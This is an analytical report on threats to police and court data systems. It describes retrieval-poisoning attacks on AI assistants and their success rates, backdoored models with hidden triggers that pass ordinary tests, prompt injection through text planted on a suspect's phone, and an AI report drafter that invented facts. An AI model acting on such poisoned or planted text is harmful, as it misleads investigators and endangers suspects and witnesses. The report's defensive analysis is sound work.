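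*PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports a 90 percent success rate after adding five false texts per question to a collection of millions. But *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that this method works only when the false texts outnumber the correct ones among the retrieved passages. Genuine documents would therefore offer some protection in a case file that records the same fact in many places.

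Newer attacks need only one document per question. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote documents that include the accepted answer, describe invented events that made it obsolete and cite authorities for the new one. The attack succeeded 61 to 91 percent of the time across three question sets and four small models. PoisonedRAG's method, also limited to one document, succeeded 22 to 46 percent of the time.

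The highest of these rates came from an unrealistically small collection, with 100 false passages and 115 to 127 genuine ones. On the largest of the three collections, with 9,139 genuine passages, the rate was 61 to 63 percent. The search retrieved at least one false document for 66 percent of those questions, which suggests that retrieval was the main obstacle to the attack and that the models usually relied on the false documents they received. Lu and colleagues didn't test any defences.

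*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tests five defences against earlier attacks and a new one, which adds a single passage of at most 100 words that names the correct answer and denies it. The defences included rewording the question, telling the model to be sceptical and having separate groups of passages vote on the answer. Each defence reduced the attacks' success in some settings, but none protected every model and question set.

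All of these experiments used public facts, such as who played a part in a film. A model may reject a false document on a subject covered in its training data, but that data won't include where a suspect spent a Tuesday night. Defences that compare documents with what the model learned in training would therefore do little to protect case files, and the attacks might work better on case files than they did in the experiments. Voting looks more promising if the votes come from independent sources, such as a phone record and a witness, rather than from several copies of one report.

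### Ordinary bad data

Police data contains many accidental errors. Clerks mistype names, officers record crimes under the wrong category, and areas with more patrols produce more recorded offences. *Predictive Blacklisting* calls accidental errors pollution and deliberate ones poisoning. It tested pollution by adding fake reports, from 1 to 15 percent of the total, in proportion to the number each contributor normally sent. An attacker would place false reports where they matter most, as the gang did with its nine. A system that tolerates many random errors may therefore still fail when an attacker chooses where to put a few.

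Pollution can also harm people on a large scale. *Gallery Sampling for Robust and Fast Face Identification* (2023) notes that wrong names and poor pictures in a gallery directly harm recognition. Even a perfectly accurate gallery can treat groups unequally. If q is the chance that a searched face falsely matches any one gallery face, the chance of at least one false match in a gallery of N faces is about

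1 − (1 − q)^N.

If q is one in a million, this probability is 1 percent for a gallery of 10,000 faces and 9.5 percent for 100,000. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) explains that false matches are more common between people of the same demographic group, so innocent people from groups with many faces in the gallery are at higher risk. Security controls on the gallery can't remove this risk, because every entry is genuine and authorised.

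When an agency finds a wrong entry, it often can't tell at first whether the error was accidental or deliberate. It can correct the entry either way, but if it suspects poisoning, it also needs to check everything else that came from the same person or login.

### Why a clean test score is not enough

Developers normally test a model on held-out data, meaning examples not used in its training. This measures accuracy on ordinary inputs, where a backdoored model is right about as often as any other. Hu's poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for the unpoisoned one. On a set of ordinary requests, the poisoned models never issued the attacker's command.

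Suppose a backdoor responds to a trigger phrase that appears in one document in 100,000. A test of 10,000 ordinary documents would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no trigger. If one did appear, the tester would probably take the single wrong answer for an ordinary mistake. A phrase that the attacker invented would never appear in ordinary documents by chance.

Testing likely triggers, such as local gang names, folder names and case-number formats, is worthwhile but can't cover every possible phrase. Held-out tests are better at finding ordinary errors, provided the test data is more reliable than the training data. If both come from the same mislabelled crime reports, the model scores well by repeating the errors.

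### Defences

Provenance records show where each item came from, who added it and when. They let an agency remove everything from a source that turns out to be compromised. Hu and colleagues argue that developers should treat the origin of training data as part of an agent's security. But provenance can't establish that a statement is true. A record may correctly show that a tip came through an anonymous web form even if the tip is false.

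Digital signatures protect data and model files after their release. The vendor signs a file with a secret key, and the agency's software checks the signature before loading the file, so an attacker who alters an update in transit can't pass it off as the vendor's. Signing is cheap and reliable, but it doesn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the vendor signed it. Agencies should also insist on file formats that store only numbers, because files in some model formats can run hidden code when opened.

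Two-person approval suits galleries and watchlists, where each change concerns one identifiable person. It would probably stop the officer who wanted to track a former partner, unless a colleague approved the change without checking it. Many recorded face searches in New York had no supervisory review, so the software should enforce the rule by blocking any gallery change until a second person has signed in to approve it. That person's account also needs protection, since an intruder who can create users could otherwise approve their own changes. Two-person approval is impractical for the contents of a seized phone, because nobody could review every message with the same care.

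Outlier detection catches crude errors, such as a stranger's face in a record with many photographs. It offers little assurance against an attacker who makes malicious entries look normal. *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that a defence based only on the surface features of a text relies on what the attacker controls. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) notes that the usual rule-of-thumb detection methods have no guaranteed detection rate.

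Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. This is true for a developer who holds both, but a police force that buys a finished model usually can't see the training data and depends on the vendor to inspect it. The force can still limit what the model can do. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, since any backdoor of this kind must eventually issue its command. As with prompt injection, such checks wouldn't catch a model that only leaves a name out of a summary.

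Rollback means returning to an earlier version of a gallery, index or model. It works well if the agency knows when the corruption began and still has a copy from before then. An attacker who adds only a few entries a month may go unnoticed until no clean backup remains. Galleries and indexes are easier to repair than a trained model, which the vendor may have to retrain from an earlier version.

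The agency also has to find every search that ran while a false entry was in place, because deleting the entry won't stop detectives who are already following a lead from it.

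## Altered records, damaged evidence and loss of service

Officers can go on using a police record that an intruder has only copied, but if the intruder changes it, anyone who looks it up afterwards will get wrong information, as will any AI tool that draws on it. Former officials raised this fear in November 2026, after reports of a suspected intrusion into the FBI's National Crime Information Center (NCIC).

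### The suspected intrusion at the FBI

Police across the United States use NCIC to check for warrants, fugitives, missing people, stolen property and criminal histories. CNN reported the intrusion on 20 November, citing two people briefed on the investigation. The next day a person familiar with the matter confirmed it to the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026), though its scope was unclear.

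*Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation* (Starks, 2026) reports that on 24 November the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told reporters an investigation was under way but would not say who was behind the hack or what they had obtained. WFTV's *FBI’s criminal database hacked over the weekend* (2026) reports that the bureau also declined to say whether the database had gone down or whether its data was still intact.

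On 4 December, the *New York Times* reported that US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using Artex, an AI tool that can automate attacks on many organisations in quick succession, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. TRT Haber's *Çin bağlantılı hackerların, yapay zeka kullanarak bazı ABD kurumlarına sızmış olabileceği iddiası* lists NCIC among the systems that unnamed officials and experts think these hackers attacked with Artex. China's embassy in Washington denied involvement. The officials have published no technical evidence, and the use of a particular tool is weak proof of who did it, because other hackers may have the same tool.

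Former officials worried about altered records as well as stolen ones. In WPXI's *FBI investigates apparent hack of law enforcement database* (2026), one of them asks whether hackers "could compromise the accuracy of the information that officers rely on". According to iDNES.cz's *Kybernetický útok na FBI*, former FBI officials believe that deleting a warrant or changing a wanted person's status would be as dangerous as a leak. Neither report claims that the intruders changed anything. A foreign intelligence service would have a reason to leave records unchanged, because an altered record might reveal its intrusion.

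### What a wrong record does

A deleted warrant is harder to notice than an invented one. Before arresting someone on an NCIC match, police normally confirm the warrant with the agency that entered it. If an intruder invented the warrant, that agency should find nothing in its own files. But if an intruder deleted a real warrant, the search returns no match, so the officer has nothing to confirm and lets the person go. To find the deletion, the agency that entered the warrant would have to compare its own list of open warrants with what NCIC returns.

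An altered record can be dangerous even if it identifies the right person. NCIC records can include a caution that the person is armed or violent. If someone removed that caution, an officer who stopped a wanted man would still make the arrest, but might approach the car alone.

Police have made wrongful arrests because of ordinary errors in such records. In 2004 an Alabama investigator arrested Bennie Dean Herring on a warrant that a neighbouring county's computer listed as active. The warrant had been recalled but the database never updated, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Herring v. United States* (2009). Within minutes, the neighbouring county's clerk looked for the paper warrant, failed to find it and alerted the clerk in the investigator's county, who rang to tell him. By then officers had searched Herring and found methamphetamine and a gun.

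In *Herring v. United States* (2009), both sides agreed that the arrest was unlawful but disputed whether prosecutors could use what the officers had found. The US Supreme Court ruled five to four that they could, because the mistake was isolated and merely negligent. It said that evidence might have to be excluded if police were reckless in maintaining their warrant records or had knowingly made false entries. An intruder's false entry doesn't clearly fit either description. A defence lawyer could argue that leaving the database poorly protected was reckless, but the ruling doesn't settle that.

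The accuracy of NCIC records was a concern long before the suspected hack, and frequent errors make tampering harder to spot. In 2019 the FBI wanted to exempt the database from parts of the Privacy Act, including rules meant to keep records accurate. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, warned that this would increase errors and misuse, and cited numerous reports of existing misuse (EPIC, 2019).

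According to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations*, suspected Russian-linked hackers who breached the US federal courts' case system in mid-2025 reportedly tried to alter records in cases involving Russian government suspects. If true, this is close to what the former FBI officials feared, but the claim comes from a single second-hand report and is unverified.

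AI tools spread a wrong record further and make it last longer. Suppose someone deletes a man's warrant on Monday, and a case-file assistant then writes a summary saying he is not wanted. The agency restores the warrant on Tuesday, but the summary stays in the file, and a detective may paste it into a report on Friday. The detective would have no reason to check the summary, since it reads like any other.

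### A phone that could attack the laboratory

An attacker can also alter evidence after police have seized it. In 2021 the developers of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, used a Cellebrite phone-extraction kit to show that a file on a seized phone could take control of the computer that was copying it (Moxie Marlinspike, writing as moxie0, 2021, *Exploiting vulnerabilities in Cellebrite UFED and Physical Analyzer from an app's perspective*).

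The kit used a program called UFED to copy the phone's data to a Windows computer and another, Physical Analyzer, to sort the data and make it searchable. Both had to open files written by many different apps, and a bug in code that opens files can let a specially made file run its own commands. Signal's team found that the software lacked standard protections against this. A harmless-looking file in any app on the phone would be enough to exploit such a bug.

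Once such a file was running its own commands, it could add or remove messages, photographs and contacts in the current report. Marlinspike wrote that it could also change every earlier and later report on the same computer, without leaving altered timestamps or failed checksums (short values used to detect changes). A file on one suspect's phone could therefore damage the evidence against other people.

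In Signal's video, the file only made UFED display a message on the screen. This proved that the file could run commands, and altering a report would have been a realistic next step, but Signal didn't publicly demonstrate that. Marlinspike offered to give Cellebrite the details only if the company disclosed the flaws its products use to get into phones. He added that future versions of Signal would put "aesthetically pleasing" files on some users' phones, without saying what the files would do.

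Within days, Cellebrite sent customers an update that limited which of its products could perform one type of iPhone extraction. The company did not say whether the update addressed Signal's findings. It said it had found no case of anyone using the flaw in practice, but did not explain how it had checked. One customer told the news site *Vice* that the update seemed to reduce exposure to attack rather than fix the problem.

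In *I Have a Lot to Say About Signal’s Cellebrite Hack* (2021), the lawyer Riana Pfefferkorn assessed what this meant for the courts. She disclosed that she had done consulting work for Signal, but also criticised the company, calling its announcement a stunt. She thought the hint about files was probably a bluff, because deliberately spoiling evidence and hacking police computers are both illegal.

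She expected the effect on past convictions to be negligible. A defendant in West Virginia had already asked for a new trial because of Signal's post, but she argued that judges would want evidence that someone had corrupted the machine or extraction used in the case. Even then, a conviction can stand if the jury would probably have reached the same verdict without the bad evidence. Prosecutors usually also have phone company records, online backups and witnesses. She thought defence lawyers in open cases had a better chance of getting permission to examine the machine.

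Pfefferkorn also pointed out that prosecutors could answer most challenges by extracting the phone's data again with another company's tool and comparing the results. This is a good test if the police still have the phone and can unlock it. The second tool has to run on a different computer, since a hostile file might have taken over the first. Older cases handled on the same computer are harder to check, because police may have returned those phones years ago. The two tools may also disagree for innocent reasons, such as reading deleted messages differently, so an examiner has to explain each difference.

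Cellebrite has had years to improve its software since then, so the 2021 flaws are weak evidence about its current products. But any program that opens files from a suspect's phone is exposed to the same kind of attack, including AI tools that read documents, pictures and recordings. If an attacker changes the extraction report in the shooting case, the language model will summarise the changed report, so even an accurate summary could leave out the gun.

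### Text and evidence made with AI

People inside the police can add false material to a system without breaking into it. In 2026 a Derbyshire police officer came under investigation over evidential material allegedly made with AI. The allegation alone doesn't establish what the officer did, but it illustrates a problem that access controls can't solve, because officers are authorised to add evidence to a case and the system will store and protect a fabricated statement just as it would a genuine one.

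Even when police use AI honestly, evidence of what it wrote can be lost if nobody keeps the draft. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One kept no record of which parts of a police report the AI had written. The software discarded its original draft once the officer moved the text into the final report. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because stored drafts would create "disclosure headaches" for customers and prosecutors.

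That reason is hard to accept from a defendant's point of view. In the Australian trial of Draft One, the draft included fabricated earlier threats against a woman's life. If an officer missed such an error and signed the report, a court would later need to know whether it came from the officer's memory or from the software. The final text can't show which, and the officer may not remember. The body-camera recording would reveal the error but not its source.

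Since January 2026, California law has required agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as the final report. A department elsewhere should ask Axon to produce the stored draft of a test report before assuming that its version of the software keeps drafts.

A stored draft would also make Phoenix's planted errors a more useful safeguard. A supervisor could compare the draft with the final report and see what else the officer changed. An officer who removed only the planted error in 50 consecutive reports might be looking only for that error.

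### How hashes and chained logs reveal changes

A laboratory that computes a hash when it copies a phone can check years later whether the copy has changed. Evidence also passes through many steps after that, and someone could alter the record of those steps. A chained log protects the record by including in each entry the hash of the one before. If e_i is the text of entry i and H is the hash function, the hash of that entry is

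h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i).

A change to any entry therefore changes its own hash and every later one.

A toy hash function can illustrate this. Each new hash is the remainder when 7 times the previous hash, plus the number in the new entry, is divided by 997. For the first entry, the previous hash is 0. In the shooting case, the log records how many messages the laboratory copied, how many of them the platform gave to the language model, and how many words the summary had. Someone later deletes one message and changes the first entry from 40,000 to 39,999 to match.

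| Entry | Number recorded | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Messages copied | 40,000, later changed to 39,999 | 120 | 119 |
| 2. Messages given to the model | 1,850 | 696 | 689 |
| 3. Words in the summary | 612 | 499 | 450 |

For example, the original second hash is 696, the remainder when 7 × 120 + 1,850 = 2,690 is divided by 997. If the attacker edits only the first entry, its hash becomes 119, but the second entry still contains the old hash of 120. Anyone who checks the log will see the mismatch.

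An attacker who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate all three hashes to make the forged log consistent, but it will end in 450 instead of the original 499. If the police gave the number 499 to the court or the defence on the day they wrote the third entry, the mismatch will expose the forgery. The same precaution also reveals if entries have been cut off the end, because the remaining chain would otherwise look complete. A chained log kept only on the agency's own server gives much less protection against an administrator.

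The attacker could easily defeat the toy function by also changing the second number from 1,850 to 1,857, which would return the second hash to 696 and the third to 499. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible results, and nobody has found a practical way to make a changed entry produce the old hash.

Chaining makes legally required deletion difficult. If a judge orders the police to erase the neighbour's statement and the log contains its text, they have to break the chain to obey. They can avoid this by keeping the text elsewhere and putting only its hash in the log. But a thief could recover something as short as a ten-digit phone number from its hash by hashing every possible number on an ordinary computer and looking for a match. The software should therefore add a long random value to the text before hashing it and store that value with the statement,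 so that it can erase both together.

When AI writes a summary, the log should record who asked for it and when, the evidence the model received, the exact question, the settings, the answer, and the versions of the model and the vendor's built-in prompt. The prompt matters because rewording a request can completely change the result, as Nakajima's tests with planted text showed. If the vendor signs each version, the agency can check that the model and prompt in use are the ones it approved.

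That check works when the agency runs the model on its own computers. If a supplier hosts the model, the agency never sees the file and must rely on the supplier's statement of which version produced the answer. Running the question again is also an imperfect test, because language models usually generate text partly at random and the supplier may have retired the old version. The agency therefore needs to keep the original answer.

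### What a hash cannot prove

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since it was hashed, but not that its contents are true. If a suspect sent himself a message falsely claiming to be at his sister's, the laboratory will hash it correctly and every later check will match. The same applies to a false tip or a statement that an officer made up with a chatbot before uploading it.

A file that takes over the extraction computer could alter the copy before the software computes its hash, as a dishonest insider could. Starting the log earlier helps only a little, because the same computer may be writing the first entries.

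A hash also cannot show that an AI summary is faithful. In the example, the log records that the model received 1,850 of the 40,000 messages and wrote a 612-word summary, so a lawyer can ask about the other 38,150. But if the message about the gun was among the 1,850 and the model left it out, the hashes will all match, so someone still has to compare the summary with the evidence.

Live databases need a different check. A seized phone's data should never change, so one hash is enough, but thousands of officers legitimately change NCIC records every day. A chained log could record each change and the login used to make it. If an intruder deleted a warrant with a stolen login, the log would show an ordinary deletion by an authorised user, and only the agency that issued the warrant could tell that the deletion was wrong. Once someone noticed, investigators could use the log to list everything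 else that login had changed and find the summaries written while the warrant was missing.

### Deleted by mistake

The largest well-known loss of British police records was caused by faulty code, not an attacker. In January 2021 a routine that removes old entries from the Police National Computer deleted many that it should have kept. Home Office staff had introduced the fault some weeks earlier. The press first reported 150,000 lost records and later about 400,000. The Home Office eventually counted 209,550 offence records relating to 112,697 people.

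The policing minister, Kit Malthouse, told parliament that the records concerned people whom police had arrested and then released without further action. Such records can still matter, for example if the same person is named in a later assault case. Senior police warned that the fault might also have removed tens of thousands of linked DNA and fingerprint records. If the record matching a crime-scene fingerprint was among them, a search would find no match, and the detective would have no way to know that the record had been deleted.

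The Home Office expected the recovery to take about 12 weeks. Engineers had to write and test new code, restore the deleted records, and then work out which ones the law had required the Home Office to delete, so that it didn't unlawfully keep data on innocent people. In the meantime, officers could fall back on their own force's files and a second national database, because the faulty routine had not run on those copies. An AI hub that replaced several databases with one would remove that protection unless it kept separate copies.

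### Working without the system

Ransomware is software that encrypts an organisation's files so that extortionists can demand payment for the key. The city of Dallas published a detailed report on the ransomware attack it suffered in 2023. A group called Royal logged in with a stolen account on 7 April and copied more than a terabyte of data over the following weeks. On 3 May the group began encrypting the city's computers.

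The computer system used to send police and fire crews to emergencies stopped working, so call takers wrote down the details by hand and dispatchers passed them on by radio. The municipal court, which deals with traffic tickets and minor offences, closed for several weeks and postponed its hearings. The city restored emergency services first and needed more than five weeks for the rest. The city reported that the work took 39,590 hours, or roughly 19 years for one full-time employee, and the council approved 8.5 million dollars to pay for the response.

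The intruders had been in the network for nearly four weeks before anyone saw an encrypted file, so a backup from 2 May might have contained their tools or altered records. Checking and rebuilding computers before reconnecting them is slow, and a court under pressure to reopen will be tempted to skip it.

An attack on the Kansas state courts that October affected criminal cases more directly. Courts in all of the state's 105 counties except Johnson County, which ran its own system, lost electronic filing and had to accept documents on paper. The first of the affected counties waited about two months to get their case records back online, and clerks then had to enter the backlog of paper filings. Paper kept the courts open, but people searching the electronic records while clerks caught up could easily have missed a recent order.

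Most AI tools are easier to do without than a dispatch system. An officer who can't use Draft One can write the report himself, provided he still gets enough practice. Losing an evidence platform is worse, because legal deadlines still apply. Police in England and Wales can usually hold a suspect for only 24 hours without charge, so a one-day outage could determine whether they charge or release him.

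Reading the messages by hand isn't a realistic substitute, because the 40,000 messages in the shooting case would take one detective about 56 hours at five seconds each. A laboratory can prepare for an outage by keeping its own copy of the phone's data, and ordinary search software, on a computer disconnected from the platform. Detectives could then run keyword searches within the first hour and leave the summary until the platform is working again.

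## What current law and security standards require

Police forces must control who logs in, record what users look up and report breaches, whether they use an AI tool or an ordinary database. Most of the documents that cover attacks on AI models are voluntary. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, but its security requirements do not yet apply to police and court systems.

| Instrument | Who it covers | Legal force | Status |
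|---|---|---|---|
| FBI's CJIS Security Policy | US agencies and contractors that handle criminal justice data from the FBI | Binding as a condition of access | Version 6.1 dates from June 2026; some audits use an older version |
| Law Enforcement Directive | Police, prosecutors and criminal courts in the EU | Binding through national laws | Applies since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems in the EU | Binding | Applies to police and court uses from 2 December 2027 |
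| EU cybersecurity standard for AI | Suppliers that choose to follow it | Voluntary, with a legal advantage | Planned for the end of 2026 |
| Data Protection Act 2018, Part 3 | UK police, prosecutors and criminal courts | Binding | Applies since May 2018; amended in 2025 |
| UK policing security policy and professional guidance | UK forces; the security policy also covers suppliers | Condition of access (security policy); professional guidance | In use |
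| UK AI cyber security code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers and operators of AI systems | Voluntary | Code from January 2025, standard from January 2026 |
| NIST's AI control overlays | Any organisation that uses NIST's security controls | Voluntary unless an authority adopts them | Proposed in August 2025, to appear in stages |
| INTERPOL and UNICRI toolkit | Police forces worldwide | Voluntary | Published in 2023, revised in 2024 |
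| UNESCO's court guidelines | Courts and tribunals worldwide | Voluntary | Published in December 2025 |

### Which records the FBI's rules protect

The main American rules are in the FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024). They bind every agency, including courts, and every contractor and company that handles criminal justice information. But the policy defines this information as data that the FBI provides, such as fingerprints, facial recognition data, criminal histories and warrant records. It doesn't cover statements that local police take or messages on phones they seize.

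In the shooting case, the FBI's rules would therefore not cover the neighbour's messages at first. If a detective added the suspect's FBI criminal history to the same case file, any assistant that indexed the file would hold protected data. Auditors in Texas check every system that processes, stores or transmits such data, according to the Texas Department of Public Safety's *CJIS Technical Audit 5.9.5 v2.0* (2026). An agency could try to keep FBI records separate, but it would probably find it easier to apply the rules to the whole platform, which would protect the neighbour only because the suspect's record was in the same system.

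The policy also stops applying to information once it is introduced in a court case, if the public could obtain it through a records request.

Agencies accept the policy, which isn't a statute, in return for access to the FBI's systems. An agency that misuses criminal histories can lose that access. This threat is serious because officers without access couldn't check for warrants, but the FBI may hesitate to carry it out for the same reason. Contractors are bound individually. In Texas, every contractor employee must sign a security addendum before getting access, according to the Texas Department of Public Safety's *CJIS Policy & Documents* (2024).

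### What changed in June 2026

Version 6.0 of the policy, from December 2024, completed a long rewrite, and version 6.1 followed in June 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2026-ISRS-001* (2026) lists the changes but prints old and new wording together, so one requirement reads "at least monthly quarterly". Readers can tell which word is new by comparing the bulletin with version 6.0.

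| Requirement | Version 6.0 | Version 6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scan systems for known vulnerabilities | Monthly | Monthly |
| Check that security updates are installed | Quarterly | Monthly |
| Minimum key length with a certified encryption module | 128 bits | 256 bits |
| Notify officials outside the agency of an incident | State or other responsible official, once confirmed | The same official and the FBI's security officer, without waiting for confirmation |

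Agencies must fix vulnerabilities found in the monthly scans within 15 days if they are critical, 30 if high-severity, 60 if medium and 90 if low. The scanners look for known software faults, such as the built-in password in Flock's plate readers. They won't detect that a language model obeys instructions in a suspect's messages, because that weakness doesn't come from a missing software update.

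The longer encryption keys will do little to prevent the kinds of theft described earlier, because nobody can currently guess even a 128-bit key by trying every possibility, and thieves who log in with a stolen password receive the data already decrypted. The policy also requires encryption of stored data only outside physically secure locations, so a server in a locked police computer room can hold unencrypted files.

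Version 6.1 clarifies that people working elsewhere, such as at home, must encrypt data in storage and in transit. That protects a witness's details if someone steals a laptop. Encryption wouldn't have stopped the infostealer in the French case, which captured a working login on a home computer.

The change to incident reporting is more useful. Under version 6.0, staff already had to report a suspected incident inside their agency immediately, within one hour at most. But the agency could wait for confirmation before telling the official who oversees its FBI access. According to the California bulletin, the agency should now notify that official immediately. Early notice matters because other agencies may share the same supplier or have used a record that an intruder altered.

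Agencies may be slow to adopt the new rule. The Texas Department of Public Safety's page announcing version 6.1 still tells agencies that suspect an incident to make contact "immediately once confirmed". The page also lists expanded cloud guidance among the key changes, but California's list does not. An agency that relied on either summary could miss something, so it should check the full text.

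The FBI's rules give less help to the people named in stolen records. An agency's incident plan must include a process for deciding whether to notify them, but the rules set no deadline. State law may require notice.

Agencies must run a public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and under the policy's guidance they should also authorise good-faith research. This would help outside researchers such as Benn Jordan, who found the open Flock cameras.

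### How the FBI's controls apply to AI

No control title in version 6.0 mentions AI, models, prompts or embeddings, and the changes California lists for version 6.1 add no such title. The guidance on malicious software mentions artificial intelligence as a way to detect such software. An agency therefore has to work out how rules written for ordinary computer systems apply to an AI model.

Some current security requirements apply easily to AI assistants. The FBI requires two-factor login for both ordinary users and administrators, which would protect an assistant's login page as well as a database's. Agencies must also limit users to the access they need. An assistant that showed a detective FBI records from a case she couldn't otherwise open would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

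The control that comes closest to covering prompt injection is input validation, which requires software to check every input that might contain protected data. The guidance warns that an attacker may hide commands in data so that a program treats the data as control information. The guidance is about older attacks such as SQL injection, but this description also fits a model that follows instructions in a note on a suspect's phone.

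The guidance recommends checking inputs against a list of acceptable values and encoding them so that a program can't mistake them for commands. A form that asks for a number from 1 to 100 can reject the word "abc", but a platform can't reject a suspect's messages for containing unexpected words. Language models also have no reliable way to separate data from commands. An agency could therefore meet the control for its web forms and database while its case-file assistant remained vulnerable to instructions planted in the text it reads.

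Metadata derived from unencrypted FBI data needs the same protection as the data itself, and cloud companies must not use it for advertising or other commercial purposes. The embeddings in a search index built from criminal histories might count as such metadata. If they do, the agency must store the index in the United States, its territories or Canada, and encrypt it whenever it is outside a secure location.

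The same rule might stop a vendor from using such an index to improve its own products, since that is a commercial purpose. But the guidance allows limited uses of metadata that the agency approves and the contract describes. Its examples include "data usage/indexing metrics", which a vendor could argue covers some of its uses of an index. The agency should settle this in the contract before it uploads anything.

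Agencies must also check at least weekly, or automatically, for unauthorised changes to software and to systems that hold FBI data. These checks should reveal if an intruder replaced a model file on the agency's own server, but they wouldn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when it was delivered.

A rule on personal data in "testing, training, and research" requires agencies to use measures such as anonymisation or invented data. The rule might apply to training a model, although "training" may refer to staff training. Either way, auditors can't yet penalise an agency for ignoring it.

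### When auditors start checking

The FBI sorted its new requirements into four priority levels. Since October 2024, auditors have been able to penalise failures to meet Priority 1 requirements and those that existed before the rewrite began. The remaining new requirements are in a grace period until 30 September 2027.

Two-factor login, vulnerability scanning, integrity checks and input validation are in the first group. New rules on backups, recovery and supplier testing are in the grace period. An American agency could therefore lack a tested backup of its case files until October 2027 without facing an FBI penalty. The ransomware attack on Dallas shows why agencies should act sooner. Version 6.0 is inconsistent about the one-hour reporting rule. A summary list marks incident reporting as an existing requirement, but the control itself has only a Priority 2 label.

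States add a further delay. According to the Texas Department of Public Safety, all audits in Texas until 31 March 2027 will use version 5.9.5, from July 2024. Agencies there are supposed to use version 6.0 to find gaps and plan spending. A Texas department that checks for missing security updates only once a quarter could therefore pass an audit in March 2027, nine months after the FBI changed the interval to a month.

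California's rules are stricter. Agencies connected to the state's law enforcement network must follow the FBI policy and review their compliance every year, according to the California Department of Justice. A vendor that claims to be "CJIS compliant" should therefore be able to state which version of the policy it complies with and who checked its compliance.

### The European rules on police data

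The EU's Law Enforcement Directive covers all personal data that police, prosecutors and criminal courts process to investigate or prosecute crime. This includes a neighbour's messages, a suspect's photograph or a tip, regardless of which agency first collected them. Member states had to implement the directive in national law by May 2018. It doesn't cover national security work, and data protection authorities can't supervise courts acting in their judicial role.

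Article 25 requires automated systems to log when users collect, alter, consult, disclose, combine or erase data. Logs of consultations and disclosures must make it possible to establish the reason, the time and, as far as possible, who was involved. Member states could give systems set up before May 2016 extra time to comply, in exceptional cases until May 2026.

A case-file assistant makes this duty harder to meet. It may retrieve passages from 20 files to answer one question from a detective, and a log of the question alone would omit most of those consultations. The directive doesn't mention retrieval, but its wording suggests that the system should log every file from which the model received a passage.

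The main security duty is in Article 29, which requires authorities to choose measures that suit the risk, taking account of cost and the state of the art. For automated processing, it also lists ten aims, one of which is that authorised users can reach only the data their authorisation covers. Legislators wrote this in 2016, but it applies directly to an AI assistant that gives a detective a passage from another team's informant file.

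Another of the directive's aims is to prevent people from entering, viewing, changing or deleting stored personal data without authority. That covers an intruder who deletes a warrant or adds a false face to a gallery. It helps less against a note that a suspect plants on his phone, because the police are authorised to enter the phone's contents into the system. The directive's aim of "integrity" is also narrower than the usual security meaning. It concerns stored data corrupted by a malfunction, as happened when faulty code deleted British police records.

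Under Article 30, an authority must report a personal data breach to its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of learning of it. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Article 31 requires it to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high, with some exceptions, such as when the stolen data was properly encrypted. The authority can also delay or withhold the notice to protect an investigation or someone else's rights.

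That last exception is reasonable when a notice would warn a suspect that he is under investigation, but it could also leave a witness unaware that a gang has her address. The exception may explain why the French ministry had not contacted the people in its stolen records. An authority should still be able to justify withholding notice from each group of people, since notifying victims is unlikely to harm most investigations.

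The NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, excludes courts and public bodies that carry out law enforcement. The Cyber Resilience Act will place duties on manufacturers of many connected products that police buy, including cameras and software. Most of these duties apply from December 2027.

### Attacks that the AI Act names

Of the binding texts compared here, only the AI Act lists attacks on models. Article 15 requires suppliers to make high-risk systems resilient to outsiders who try to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model.

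Confidentiality attacks presumably include membership inference and inversion. Prompt injection isn't on the Act's list of attacks. A regulator could treat a planted message as an adversarial example, which the Act describes as an input designed to make the model err. The general duty of resilience would probably cover prompt injection too, but suppliers have no specific instruction to test for it.

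The Act's wording leaves other gaps. It uses "data poisoning" to mean manipulation of training data, so only the general duty seems to apply to a false photograph in a face gallery or a forged note in a search index. Article 15 also refers to "unauthorised third parties", which does not easily describe an officer who misuses his own login.

Whether a tool is high-risk depends on its purpose. The list in the Act includes:

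- remote biometric identification, which covers police face search
- tools that police use to assess the reliability of evidence
- tools that assess a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim
- tools that profile people during an investigation
- tools that help judges research or interpret facts and law

A phone-analysis platform that looks for contradictions between witness statements would probably count as assessing the reliability of evidence, but a tool that only transcribes interviews probably wouldn't. Tools that write summaries or draft reports are harder to classify because the list doesn't mention them. A supplier can also seek an exemption by arguing that a listed tool performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence a decision, but tools that profile people don't qualify. The list doesn't name license plate readers.

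This classification matters when a suspect plants text on his phone. If the supplier classifies its summariser as a preparatory tool, Article 15 doesn't apply, even though the summary may determine which messages a detective reads. Authorities can challenge the classification, but someone would have to examine it first.

For remote biometric identification, the Act adds rules on logs and human checks. The log must record when each search took place, which gallery it used and who verified the result. It must also keep the input data for any search that led to a match. If a disguise prevents a match, the Act does not require the log to keep the image an investigator would need to discover the disguise.

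At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Police can be exempted if EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate. The second check would help catch a false match to an innocent person, but would do little to catch a gallery photograph stored under the wrong name.
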